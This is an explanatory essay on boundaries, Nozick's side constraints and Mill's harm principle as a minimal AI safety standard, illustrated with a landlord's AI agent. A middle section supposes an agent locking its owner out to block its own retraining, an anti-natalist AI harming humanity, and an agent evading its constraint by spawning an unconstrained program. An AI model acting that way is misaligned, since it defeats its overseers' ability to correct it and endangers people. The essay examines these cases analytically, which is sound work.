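# Non-interference, the harm principle and personal boundaries as a minimal standard for AI safety

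## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI safety researchers often ask how to build an artificial intelligence that pursues what people value. The minimal standard is a less demanding proposal, under which an AI is safe enough if it never invades people's bodies, property or decision-making. Each person has a boundary around the things over which that person alone has authority. Whatever goal its owner sets, the AI may not act on anything inside someone's boundary without that person's consent. Doing so is a boundary crossing, even if it leaves the person no worse off.

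The proposal is an alternative to teaching an AI the whole of human values. That larger ambition grew out of a worry that a capable system may fulfil narrow instructions in ways nobody wanted. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) gives the example of recommender systems, whose goal is to keep users on a website. Critics claim that these systems push users toward more extreme views because that makes the users more predictable. Teaching an AI the full set of human values is meant to prevent such failures, but people disagree about values, and a regulator who wanted to require "human values" of every AI would first have to specify which ones.

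For example, the landlord of a block of flats might tell an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to raise the building's income. The agent can send messages, draft contracts, hire tradesmen and operate the electronic locks. Under the ambitious approach, it would need to learn what the landlord, the tenants and perhaps the neighbours care about, weigh all of it, and act on the result. Under the minimal standard, it needs to know which acts would invade somebody's boundaries, and it looks for other ways to raise income.

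One attraction of such a rule is that people who disagree about what is good can still accept it. The landlord and the tenants can disagree about what a fair rent is and still agree that nobody should go through the other's letters. Bajgar and Horenovsky base their case on this kind of agreement. They borrow the legal theory concept of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties accept the same result for their own religious, ethical or political reasons. As evidence that people agree on enough for this to be useful, they cite the fact that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and has courts and police to give that protection a definite meaning.

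Inaction also seems to satisfy the standard, except perhaps when the agent has already promised something or already runs the heating. An agent that opens no door and sends no letter crosses nobody's boundary, whereas an agent told to maximise the tenants' welfare would fail by doing nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky want to keep AI systems out of people's autonomous sphere but decline to say what the systems' positive function should be, so the same rule could bind the landlord's agent, an agent that works for the tenants' association, and a program that schedules operations in a hospital.

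### Body, property, decisions

The body is the easiest protected sphere to picture. A nurse who draws blood from a patient after he has refused crosses his boundary, even if the test does him good. A neighbour who takes a bicycle from someone's shed for the afternoon crosses the owner's property boundary, and returning it cleaner than before does not change that. Decisions are less tangible. A car dealer who winds back an odometer takes over a choice that belonged to the buyer by controlling the facts the buyer would use to make it, even though he doesn't touch the buyer or steal anything from his house.

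Older political philosophy already contains most of this list. John Stuart Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *J.S. Mill’s great principle*). This covers the body and, on a natural reading, decisions, but it does not mention property. The philosopher Robert Nozick limited the legitimate state to protecting people against "force, theft, fraud" and to enforcing contracts. Those wrongs match the spheres fairly well, because force violates the body, theft takes property, and fraud interferes with decisions.

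Of the three spheres, the sphere of decisions has the least settled rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky list life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture among the rights that an international convention on AI would almost certainly protect. They include a right not to be lied to by AI systems, which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, only among the rights that might be added once people agree on them.

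### What the landlord's agent may do

The table sorts some of the agent's options. It assumes an ordinary lease, under which the tenant controls the flat until the term ends.

| What the agent does | Whose authority the act touches | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks a flat and sends a contractor in while the tenant is at work | The tenant's, over the flat | Forbidden without consent |
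| Opens tenants' mail to learn who could pay more | The tenant's, over letters and messages | Forbidden without consent |
| Tells a tenant that the lease ends in June when it runs to December | The tenant's, over whether to stay | Forbidden |
| Offers a tenant money to leave early | The tenant's, but the tenant decides | Open |
| Raises the rent at renewal as far as the law allows | The landlord's, over the terms of the next lease | Open |
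| Keeps quiet when a tenant overlooks a housing subsidy | Nobody's | Open |

The locked flat shows that someone can own a property without having the authority to let others into it. The landlord owns the building, but he has let the flat, and the tenant decides who may enter while the lease runs. The landlord's instruction therefore doesn't give the agent enough permission, because he cannot waive a right that the tenant holds. This matters for AI agents generally, since an agent takes orders from one person and its acts affect many others.

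The mail case shows how crossing a boundary differs from causing harm. Suppose the agent reads a tenant's letters, finds nothing useful, and reseals the envelopes. The tenant loses no money and never finds out. A rule against harm might not clearly forbid this, but the minimal standard does, because the letters were the tenant's to open.

The false date, by contrast, interferes with the tenant's decision whether to stay, which is the kind of case the sphere of decisions exists to cover. She moves out in June of her own accord, without anyone forcing a lock, and the agent relets the flat at a higher price. The body is hardly involved unless the agent hires somebody to carry a tenant out.

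The standard permits some unkind acts, such as a lawful rent rise that pushes out a family after twenty years in the building. It also permits the agent to argue with tenants, plead with them or make them offers. Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, similarly allowed persuading a man for his own good but not compelling him.

### Consent, rights, duties and interference

Consent is a person's permission for an act that would otherwise be a boundary crossing. Nozick (1974) wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the point with boxing. Everyone has a right not to be struck on the nose, and a boxer waives it by agreeing to the match. In the landlord's building, a tenant who lets a plumber in on Tuesday to mend the boiler has consented only to that visit, not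 to a second one on Thursday or to the plumber photographing the papers on her desk for the agent. A tenant can also consent in advance, for instance by signing a lease that allows an inspection once a year after proper notice.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a person can consent to. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that a person cannot authorize someone else to kill him, because he has no right to take his own life and so cannot give that right to another. Nozick disagreed, holding that a person may consent to anything being done to himself unless he has taken on an obligation to a third party not to allow it. The minimal standard as stated does not settle this dispute, which matters little for the landlord's agent but would matter a good deal for an AI that gives medical care.

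A negative right is a right against interference, which others can respect by doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a trivial example, a person's right to scratch her nose, to show that an ordinary right of this sort has two parts. She has no obligation to refrain, and everyone else has an obligation not to stop her. Philosophers call the first part a liberty-right and the second a claim-right. The minimal standard consists of claim-rights, such as the tenant's claim that nobody enter, read or deceive, which rules out those acts for the agent.

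A positive duty, by contrast, is a duty to help, warn, protect or provide. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of a state's obligation to pay social benefits, and they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or a pension. The minimal standard imposes no positive duties of its own, so the agent may keep quiet about the overlooked subsidy. The landlord may have a duty to heat the flats, but that duty comes from the lease he signed.

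Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that many positive rights have a negative side. A right to health care mainly obliges the state to provide it, but it also implies that nobody should block a patient's way to the clinic. Similarly, the standard would not require the landlord's agent to tell a tenant about the subsidy, but it would forbid the agent to intercept her application, because that would interfere with her.

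Interference is an act that removes, blocks or replaces an option a person would otherwise have had. It overlaps only partly with boundary crossing. Secretly reading someone's mail crosses a boundary but may not remove any option. A lawful rent rise removes the option of staying at the old price, so on a literal reading it is an interference, but it crosses no boundary because the landlord is entitled to set the terms of the next lease. "Non-interference" is therefore a loose name for the standard, which forbids boundary crossings but permits many interferences. Human rights law makes a similar distinction. As Bajgar and Horenovsky describe it, a court that finds an interference with a right must still decide whether the law permits it, and sometimes it does.

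### Where the idea comes from

The proposal applies ideas from Mill and Nozick to AI. Mill argued that power may be used over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Nozick supplied the terms "boundary" and "crossing", and he treated rights as side constraints, which are rules that exclude certain actions rather than goals to promote.

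An early application to AI is *Godseed*, a short essay by the computer scientist Eray Özkural (2014). Özkural sought an alternative to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, who had argued that an AI built without human values would produce a future worthless to humans. He considered simpler goals for a very powerful AI, such as preserving life and culture, maximising the number of free minds, or maximising wisdom, and found that each could turn dangerous if the AI pursued it zealously. A machine whose only goal is to learn more, for example, might torture people to measure their tolerance of pain.

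Özkural's response was to put limits around the goal, whatever it might be. Some limits are physical, such as a fixed region of space and time or an energy budget, and the machine stops and waits for a new command when it reaches them. Another, which he called a "non-interference clause", generalises Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Özkural thought this clause was harder to specify than the physical limits, because the AI would first have to recognise which things are living or intelligent.

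He offered several versions of the clause, which give different results when applied to the landlord's building. The strictest requires the AI to avoid "any kind of physical interaction with any agent", which would rule out a handshake and perhaps the delivery of a letter. A second forbids only physical damage, so the AI could read the mail and lie about the lease. The last forbids any action that would shorten an agent's life. It might prohibit a lawful rent rise that drove a frail tenant into a damp basement, yet allow many minor injuries. None of the versions mentions consent, property or decisions, so the clause is a precursor to the minimal standard rather than a statement of it.

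A revised version of the essay comes closer by adding a "prime directive" against interfering with the activities of any other intelligent agent. It suggests expressing this mathematically by having the AI try to stay statistically independent, in one direction, of the other agent's causal neighbourhood. Özkural remarked that a machine with only this constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", and he wanted to add social instincts.

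The idea reappeared in several places from 2022. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, began a series of essays on boundaries that year. The first, which the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) carried in July, presents boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions". Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes this definition along with Critch's examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence round a family's yard and a digital firewall. His definition concerns causal structure, whereas a boundary in the minimal standard concerns who has authority, though the tenant's front door is a boundary in both senses. From late 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, used Critch's notion in his plans for an AI that would keep people's boundaries intact. Bajgar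 and Horenovsky, whose article appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2023, based their boundary on law and proposed negative human rights as constraints on every civilian AI system, whatever its goal.

Bajgar and Horenovsky claim less for their constraints than the words "safe enough" imply. They call their proposal a partial contribution that may need to be combined with suitable positive goals and other safety precautions. The minimal standard claims both that every AI should respect people's boundaries and that doing so makes an AI safe, but one can accept the first claim without the second.

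## Nozick's side constraints as a rule for choosing actions

A list of forbidden acts doesn't tell an agent how to choose among the others, but Nozick described a way to do so in the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. An agent that treats rights as side constraints first rules out every available action that would violate somebody's rights. It then picks the remaining action that best serves its goal. The goal plays no part in the first step, so the landlord's agent never considers how much money a tenant's mail might be worth. Nozick added that he wasn't implying that morality sets any mandatory goal, which suits a standard meant to bind agents with very different jobs.

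The rule is a constrained choice. Write *G(a)* for how well an action *a* serves the goal, and *V(a)* for the number of violations the agent itself commits by doing *a*. The side-constraint rule is then:

maximise *G(a)*, choosing only among actions with *V(a)* = 0.

An engineer might instead put violations into the objective as a cost. If *p* is the penalty for each violation, the rule becomes:

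maximise *G(a)* − *p* × *V(a)*.

A penalty for violations leaves every action available, so the agent will commit a violation whenever the gain is larger than the penalty.

Nozick's own contrast was with what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", which keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces total happiness with the total of rights violations. It counts violations by everybody, including people the agent has never met. If *W(a)* is the number that anyone at all will commit once the agent has done *a*, the rule is:

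minimise *W(a)*.

A utilitarian of rights tries to minimize the total of rights violations. Nozick allowed for these to be weighted, so that a killing could count for more than a trespass. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If that lowered the total, a utilitarian of rights would have to punish the innocent man.

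### One violation against five

Suppose a gang is going to break into five flats in the landlord's building tonight, and the police cannot spare anyone. The only window that overlooks the gang's way in belongs to a sixth tenant, who is away and can't be reached. Her lease has no clause for emergencies. A guard in her flat would stop all five burglaries, while a guard in the courtyard would stop two. The guard costs £500 in either place, and each burglary costs the landlord £1,000 in repairs. The agent's goal is to keep the landlord's costs down.

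| Option | Violations by the agent | Violations by the gang | Total | Cost to the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | £5,000 |
| Guard in the courtyard | 0 | 3 | 3 | £3,500 |
| Guard in the sixth flat | 1 | 0 | 1 | £500 |

The side constraint rules out opening the sixth flat, so the agent compares the two remaining options. It posts the guard in the courtyard because £3,500 is less than £5,000, and the gang robs three households that the agent could have spared. Under the utilitarianism of rights, the agent opens the sixth flat because one violation is fewer than three or five.

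Using the sixth flat saves £3,000 compared with the courtyard, so an agent with a penalty opens the door if the penalty is below £3,000 and leaves it shut if the penalty is higher. Suppose the designers choose £5,000 to be careful, which is high enough for the cases they have thought of, and one night the gang picks ten flats. A guard in the courtyard still stops only two burglaries, so the landlord's bill is £8,500. Using the sixth flat costs £500 plus the £5,000 penalty, so the agent lets the guard in.

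An infinite penalty would avoid this. In a footnote, Nozick discussed whether such a penalty would differ from a constraint at all. An agent could give infinite negative weight to its own violations, so that no number of violations by others outweighed one of its own. Nozick called such ways of rewriting a constraint as a goal "gimmicky" and thought a careful definition should not count the result as a goal-based view. In the burglary case, the infinite penalty and the constraint lead to the same choice. This holds only if the penalty is limited to the agent's own violations, because a very large weight on everybody's violations would send the guard into the sixth flat.

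Neither rule helps an agent choose when every option violates a right, because the constraint rules out all the options and the infinite penalty makes them equally bad. Similarly, William D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that prohibiting every act above some level of risk gives an AI no basis for preferring the less harmful of two prohibited acts, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction. An agent under the minimal standard should rarely be in this position, since doing nothing usually violates no negative right. More often, it will have no permissible way to reach its goal, which Nozick accepted as a possible result of side constraints. For example, the landlord's agent may sometimes have to report that it cannot empty a flat by Friday.

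Striking out acts that violate rights also assumes that the agent can tell which acts those are. Nozick's constraint against aggression allows force in self-defence, even against someone who is a threat through no fault of his own, such as a man someone has thrown down a well at you. Nozick left open what one may do to innocent people whom an aggressor has strapped to the front of his tanks. Acts that might cross a boundary raise another problem, which he handled separately through compensation.

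### The separateness of persons and the paradox of deontology

Nozick's argument for constraints starts with the sacrifices people make in their own lives. It makes sense to go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person undergoes the treatment and gets the benefit. Nozick argued that this reasoning doesn't justify making some people sacrifice so that others gain more, because society is not a being that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good: "There are only individual people, different individual people ..." If the agent lets a guard into the sixth flat, the tenant suffers the intrusion and five other people get the benefit.

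The argument does not justify the whole minimal standard. Nozick conceded that it forbids sacrificing one person for another but not using force on someone for her own good. To forbid that too, he thought, one must stress that each person has her own life to lead. The minimal standard also forbids the agent from entering a tenant's flat to throw away her cigarettes for her own good, so it depends on this further step.

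*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's chapter slides from "some" to "all", and from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can agree that people's separateness makes it wrong to use the sixth tenant's flat to save the landlord a repair bill, yet doubt that using it would be wrong if the gang were planning five murders. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

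Many deontologists, who hold that duties and permissions do not rest primarily on how good an act's consequences are, let constraints give way when the gain is very large. As D'Alessandro describes this moderate view, killing one person to save one other is unacceptable, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. Nozick's comparison with a borrowed tool counts against this compromise. If the lender allows a certain use only when the gain exceeds a set amount, the object is still a tool, even for that use. By this comparison, a person whose rights yield to a large enough gain is to that extent still a resource for others.

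A more basic objection is that the five other tenants are also separate persons, each with a single life, and the gang invades their homes too. If violations are so bad, it seems odd to refuse to commit one to prevent five. Nozick raised this question himself. It is usually called the paradox of deontology, a name D'Alessandro traces to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *Civic Trust*, Preston-Roedder calls it a commonplace that we may not harvest one person's organs to save others who need transplants, or steal a wallet to give the money to famine relief, but he finds the attempts to explain why such constraints hold unsatisfactory at best.

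The most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative. They limit what each agent may do, rather than setting an outcome that everyone should bring about. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* apply this to a sheriff who could prevent several killings by killing an innocent man. Nozick's constraint forbids the sheriff to kill but does not require him to stop others from killing, so he faces no conflicting requirements. He may save the victims if he can do so without violating anyone's rights. Likewise, the landlord's agent may post a guard in the courtyard but may not use the sixth flat.

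This reply shows that the rule is consistent, but it does not explain why an agent's own trespass should matter more to it than five equally serious burglaries. Nozick acknowledged that consistency was not enough when he defended a position against the charge of inconsistency.

Another argument for giving an AI side constraints is practical and does not depend on the separateness of persons. Opening the sixth flat prevents five burglaries only if the agent is right about the gang. If the tip was false, an agent under the side constraint has wasted £500 on a guard in the courtyard, whereas an agent that minimises violations has sent a stranger into someone's home for nothing. Anyone who wanted to get into the sixth flat could invent a story about five burglaries to persuade the second agent. This is a fairly good reason to build the constraint into a machine even if the paradox has no satisfying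 answer, although it is weaker where the agent's information is very reliable and the threatened violations are grave.

### Future selves, copies and successors

An agent-relative rule allows an agent to treat its own violations differently from other people's. D'Alessandro considers an AI that expects to commit violations itself in the future. His example is an anti-natalist AI, which believes it is wrong to create new people because their lives will contain suffering. If its rule is agent-relative, it presumably would not exterminate humanity to stop people from having children, since those wrongs would be other people's. But it may expect humans to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, which would make the wrongs its own.

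Philosophers often take a constraint to cover an agent's later acts, as in the formula that each agent should *ensure* that she does not kill innocent people. D'Alessandro points out that this wording is ambiguous. On one reading, an AI should minimise the number of wrongs it will ever commit. He argues that killing or disabling about 10¹⁰ people now would then be an easy choice if it avoided a high probability of helping to create 10²³ or even 10³⁸ beings later. On the other reading, the AI should minimise its future wrongs without committing any wrong in the process. Philosophers have defended both readings, so a designer could adopt the first, dangerous one from a respectable source.

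The argument also depends on which systems an AI would regard as itself. D'Alessandro's clearest case is a modified system that keeps most of its architecture, memory and beliefs. He compares it to a man who learns that brain surgery will turn him into a sadistic murderer and who feels responsible for preventing those crimes. An exact duplicate is harder to classify, though on some theories of personal identity it is the same person as the original. An AI that regarded its copies as separate beings might still feel responsible for them, as a parent does for a child, because it helped bring them about and could foresee how people would use them. D'Alessandro is less sure about a successor that humans build because the original refused to cooperate.

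The same problem can arise in the landlord's building. Suppose the landlord plans to retrain his agent on Monday to open all forty tenants' mail. Over the weekend, the agent could prevent this by locking him out of his own computer, which would be one violation against him. Let *F(a)* be the number of violations the agent expects to commit later if it does *a* now, counting the retrained agent's violations as its own.

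| Wording of the rule | In symbols | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise your own violations, now and later | Minimise *V(a)* + *F(a)* | Locks the landlord out: 1 violation instead of 40 |
| Minimise your later violations, but commit none now | Minimise *F(a)* among actions with *V(a)* = 0 | Leaves the computer alone and looks for permitted ways to stop the retraining |
| Commit no violation now | Maximise *G(a)* among actions with *V(a)* = 0 | Leaves the computer alone and carries on with its work |

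The agent acts against the landlord only if the rule is worded to add present and future violations together. Under the rule "commit none now", the lockout is never an option, however many letters the retrained agent would open.

D'Alessandro doubts that an agent which minimises its later violations by permitted means would be safe. Such an agent might judge that sterilising everyone by non-lethal means was permissible, at least compared with helping to create countless new lives. It might also persuade a small group of leaders who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. The minimal standard rules out sterilisation without consent, because that invades the body, but it allows honest persuasion, so some of the danger remains. D'Alessandro thinks that theories centred on self-ownership, which are closely related to the minimal standard, may avoid part of the problem, since creating a person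 need not involve using that person impermissibly. He still doubts that they offer a simple route to safety.

The wording that forbids only present violations is closest to Nozick's rule, and it gives the agent no reason to campaign against its own retraining. But the agent's goal could still give it such a reason. D'Alessandro discusses the view that anyone who takes a constraint seriously should also prefer a world in which others keep it. An AI with that preference would promote rule-following by every permitted means, and it might be very persuasive.

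A loosely worded exception for self-defence could cause trouble too. D'Alessandro mentions the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a person may lie to a would-be murderer if telling the truth would make her a tool of evil. An anti-natalist AI might see itself in that position and regard attacking its users as self-defence. The minimal standard would rule out this excuse, provided that only people have boundaries and machines do not. Retraining the landlord's agent would then cross no boundary belonging to the agent, although the tenants could still complain about what the landlord meant to do with it.

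An agent banned only from present violations could get round the ban by delegating. It might start a second program without the constraint and leave that program to open the mail. Starting such a program must therefore count as a violation by the agent at the time it starts it. This doesn't bring back the duty to prevent future wrongs by whatever means necessary, because it forbids one of the agent's own acts and doesn't permit the agent to interfere with the landlord.

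### When rights clash with what everyone prefers

Rights can also conflict with the seemingly harmless goal of giving people what they want. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no method of deriving society's preferences from individual preferences can meet three modest conditions and always leave a best option. The method must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must too (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must have some authority over their own affairs, meaning that for each of them there is at least one pair of outcomes that society ranks as that person does.

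Sen's example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. The proof takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's affair. He prefers nobody, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
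2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's affair. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer that Prude should read it rather than Lewd, so society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

The ranking goes round in a circle, and for each outcome there is another that society prefers.

The two private choices share the outcome in which nobody reads, but the conflict can also arise when the choices have no outcome in common. Suppose one person has authority over the pair *x* and *y*, and another over the pair *z* and *w*. The first ranks the four outcomes *w, x, y, z*, from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y, z, w, x*. The first person's authority puts *x* above *y*, and unanimity puts *y* above *z*. The second person's authority then puts *z* above *w*, and unanimity puts *w* above *x*, which makes the ranking circular.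 The conflict also extends beyond liberal accounts of freedom. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) finds a version of it in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account.

Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed rights. In the opening of his reply, reproduced on the blog Surely Some Mistake? (2003), he argues that the mistake is to treat a right to choose among alternatives as a right to fix their order in a social ranking. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and this settles some features of the world. A social ranking may then decide among the remaining outcomes, "if there are any choices left to make!" (also quoted by Mezzetti).

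In the book case, the two men's decisions leave no further choice to make. Prude declines to read, which removes "Prude reads", and Lewd decides to read, which removes "nobody reads". Lewd therefore gets the book. No circular ranking arises because nobody has tried to rank the three outcomes, but both men would have preferred Prude to read it. Nozick's reply avoids the contradiction by giving up the guarantee that society never ends up with an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

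An AI that must both respect people's spheres and satisfy their preferences therefore needs a rule for which instruction comes first. If a household assistant looking after the only copy of the book merges the two instructions into one ranking of outcomes, some other outcome will always rank higher than the current one. It would take the book from Prude and put it on the shelf, hand it to Lewd, pass it back to Prude, and start again. If rights come first, the assistant lets each man decide whether to read the book and gives it to Lewd.

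Even if the assistant knows that both men would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd, it may not make Prude read it, because a preference between two outcomes is not consent. Prude has not agreed to read anything. The assistant could suggest a bargain in which Prude reads the book and Lewd gives up his turn. If both men accept, they have used their rights to reach the outcome they both prefer, and the assistant has crossed no boundary.

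Such a bargain may not hold, though, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. To make sure Prude kept his word, the assistant would have to watch him read, and Prude would have to consent to that as well.

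## Mill's harm principle as a limit on coercion and as a rule of conduct

Mill's harm principle is narrower than Nozick's side constraints, which bind whoever acts, because it limits only the power of society over its members. In *On Liberty*, Mill applied it to whatever society does to people "in the way of compulsion and control", through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. Society may use either against someone's will only to prevent harm to others. Unlike Nozick, Mill defended his principle without appealing to "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility", and argued that liberty serves people's permanent interests as beings who can improve.

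The principle protects self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct that affects only the person herself "directly, and in the first instance". Mill added this qualification because almost anything that affects a person can affect others through her. A man who gambles away his savings will spend less at the local shop, but his gambling affects the shopkeeper only indirectly. Mill also included conduct that affects other people with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", so the principle protects a climbing party as well as a lone climber.

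The principle covers only adults. Mill thought others must protect children against their own actions, and he also considered despotism legitimate over "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Few people would defend the second exclusion now, but it shows that the principle's protection depends on who decides which people are mature. An AI that knew far more than its users might judge all of them unfit to run their own lives, and the principle would then protect none of them. Mill's own test was less demanding, since he asked whether people can improve through conviction or persuasion, and for individuals he accepted the age fixed by law.

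### Harm as a condition for interference

Under Mill's principle, harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* quotes his explanation that once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". Society may well decide to leave the person alone.

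Mill's own example is fair competition. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession, or comes top in an examination, gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of others. The losers suffer real setbacks, but society has no reason to protect them from losing. Glod explains in *Mill’s Applications of the Harm Principle* that Mill thought competition served the general interest and wanted society to step in only against means such as force and fraud.

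A rule that said "do no harm" would treat these cases differently. Suppose ten people want the same flat, and an AI agent writes an excellent application for one of them. If losing the flat counts as a harm, the agent has helped to harm nine people. Under Mill's principle, society could consider restricting such applications, but would presumably decide not to.

### Two ways to apply the principle to an AI

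Mill wrote about a society and its members, and an AI could take either place. If it takes society's place, it holds power over people. It can block a payment, report a user to the police, restrict an account or refuse something a person needs, and the principle limits when it may do so. If it takes a member's place, its own conduct might hurt somebody, and its designers turn Mill's condition for interference into a ban on harming others.

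The two translations can lead to different responses to the same request. Suppose a healthy forty-year-old woman asks an AI assistant to plan a ten-day water-only fast. She understands the risks, including fainting and dangerous changes in her blood salts, and nobody depends on her for care.

Under the first translation, the assistant may not lock her accounts, force her to eat or get someone else to stop her, because her own good does not justify compulsion. The assistant may tell her the plan is foolish and try to talk her out of it. The principle does not require it to write the plan.

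Under the second translation, the assistant must ask whether its plan would harm her. If "harm" has its everyday meaning, making someone worse off, the plan might well harm her, and the assistant should decline. But the same rule could permit an intrusion that the first translation forbids. If the assistant also runs her calendar, it could secretly change the dates so that she stops after three days. She would probably end up healthier, so a ban on making people worse off gives no clear reason against the change.

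An AI model's refusal can be an exercise of power, depending on the circumstances. Someone who can find a fasting plan in any bookshop loses little when one assistant declines to write one. If the same assistant controls access to her medical records and refuses to release them until she gives up the fast, it is using that control to compel her. A refusal also matters more if most people rely on a few models that all refuse the same things.

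A human dietitian who declined to help could also defend her refusal as an exercise of her own freedom. Mill allowed people to act on their low opinion of someone's choices, for instance by avoiding his company, because in doing so they exercise their own individuality. By the same reasoning, the dietitian need not spend her time planning other people's fasts. An AI could use this defence only if its own freedom mattered morally, which is disputed.

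The second translation therefore loses part of Mill's argument. His principle includes a presumption of liberty, under which anyone who wants to restrain a person must first show that the person's conduct harms others. This presumption protects beings whose freedom matters. If an AI has no claim to liberty, its designers may restrict it without proving harm and may forbid harmless acts as a precaution. They should still consider its users' liberty, because every restriction on the AI also limits the help people can get from it.

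Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells a model to weigh a person's welfare against her autonomy when she wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, and generally to lean towards autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the company's models to encourage or enable self-harm. Claude would have some reason to help with the fast, perhaps with warnings, while under OpenAI's rule the response depends largely on whether the fast counts as self-harm. That can be hard to tell, because a woman fasting for religious reasons and a woman with an eating disorder might send the same message.

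Neither rule is exactly Mill's. Anthropic's rule gives some weight to the woman's own welfare. Mill would not have accepted her welfare as a reason to compel her, but Anthropic's rule is about whether to help her, and Mill's principle leaves a helper free to decline.

Mill was also more suspicious of advice when the adviser profits from it. He thought society must tolerate gambling, but was unsure whether it must tolerate the keeper of a gambling house. Glod suspects that Mill would have defended regulating algorithms that nudge people into imprudent decisions. If so, an assistant that earned a commission on fasting products might deserve less freedom to recommend a fast than one that earned nothing. Glod finds this part of Mill unconvincing, because a seller's motive does not show that the buyer's choice was less her own. He sees no need for a special rule unless the seller's influence weakens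 her agency as much as force or fraud would.

The power to prevent harm also needs limits. Mill thought governments were more likely to abuse prevention than punishment, because people could misuse almost any freedom. He would have let the law place special restrictions on a man who had already been violent when drunk, but not on drinkers in general. By the same reasoning, an AI that can report or restrict its users should not do so merely because someone asking about poisons might be a poisoner.

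### Non-interference when an AI ranks outcomes

An AI with power over people often has to choose between them. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) studied whether a method for making such choices could respect the principle, inspired by Mill, that society should not penalise a person after a change in her situation that affects no one else.

The principle applies to methods that rank outcomes using a number for how well off each person is in each one. Suppose such a method ranks outcome A above outcome B. If one person's numbers then change in the same direction in both outcomes, everybody else's stay the same, and she is still better off in A, the method may not rank B above A.

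For example, the landlord's agent has one ground-floor flat to let, and both Ann and Ben want it. In outcome A Ann gets the flat, and in outcome B Ben does. Ann then has an accident that doesn't affect Ben but leaves her worse off in both outcomes.

| | Outcome A: Ann gets the flat | Outcome B: Ben gets the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | Ann 10, Ben 4, total 14 | Ann 5, Ben 8, total 13 |
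| After the accident | Ann 5, Ben 4, total 9 | Ann 4, Ben 8, total 12 |

An agent that maximises total welfare gives the flat to Ann before the accident and to Ben afterwards. Ann would still be better off with the flat, but she loses it because she had the accident. The non-interference principle forbids the switch.

Mariotti and Veneziani proved that this demand, though it looks modest, is very hard to meet in full. Every method that satisfies both this demand and unanimity is dictatorial, meaning that a single person's preferences always decide the ranking. Unanimity requires the method to rank one outcome above another whenever everyone does.

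The example partly shows why, since the principle sets no limit on how much Ann's situation can change. Once the agent has ranked A above B, it cannot switch to B even if Ann's advantage from the flat shrinks from five units to a tenth of a unit, while Ben still loses four. An agent bound by this principle can hardly balance one person's gains against another's losses.

The result depends on applying the principle without restriction. Mariotti and Veneziani (2013), in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*, had already found that restricted versions are compatible with standard ways of ranking outcomes. One version applies only to people who have become worse off, as Ann has. This version allows consistent rankings and is closely connected to egalitarian ones, but an agent that maximises total welfare still violates it in Ann's case.

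The minimal standard avoids the theorem much as Nozick avoided Sen's, because it restricts what the agent may do and doesn't rank outcomes. It also gives the agent no basis for choosing between Ann and Ben. Neither has a right to the flat yet, so letting it to either one crosses no boundary.

### What counts as harm

The second translation is only as clear as its definition of harm. The Victorian Web describes the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that to harm someone is to frustrate her desires. If a fanatical Nazi wants all Jews dead, then a Jew who goes quietly about his business harms the Nazi by staying alive. Hare thought the Jew's desire to live would outweigh the Nazi's desire in practice, but the Nazi is still harmed under this definition.

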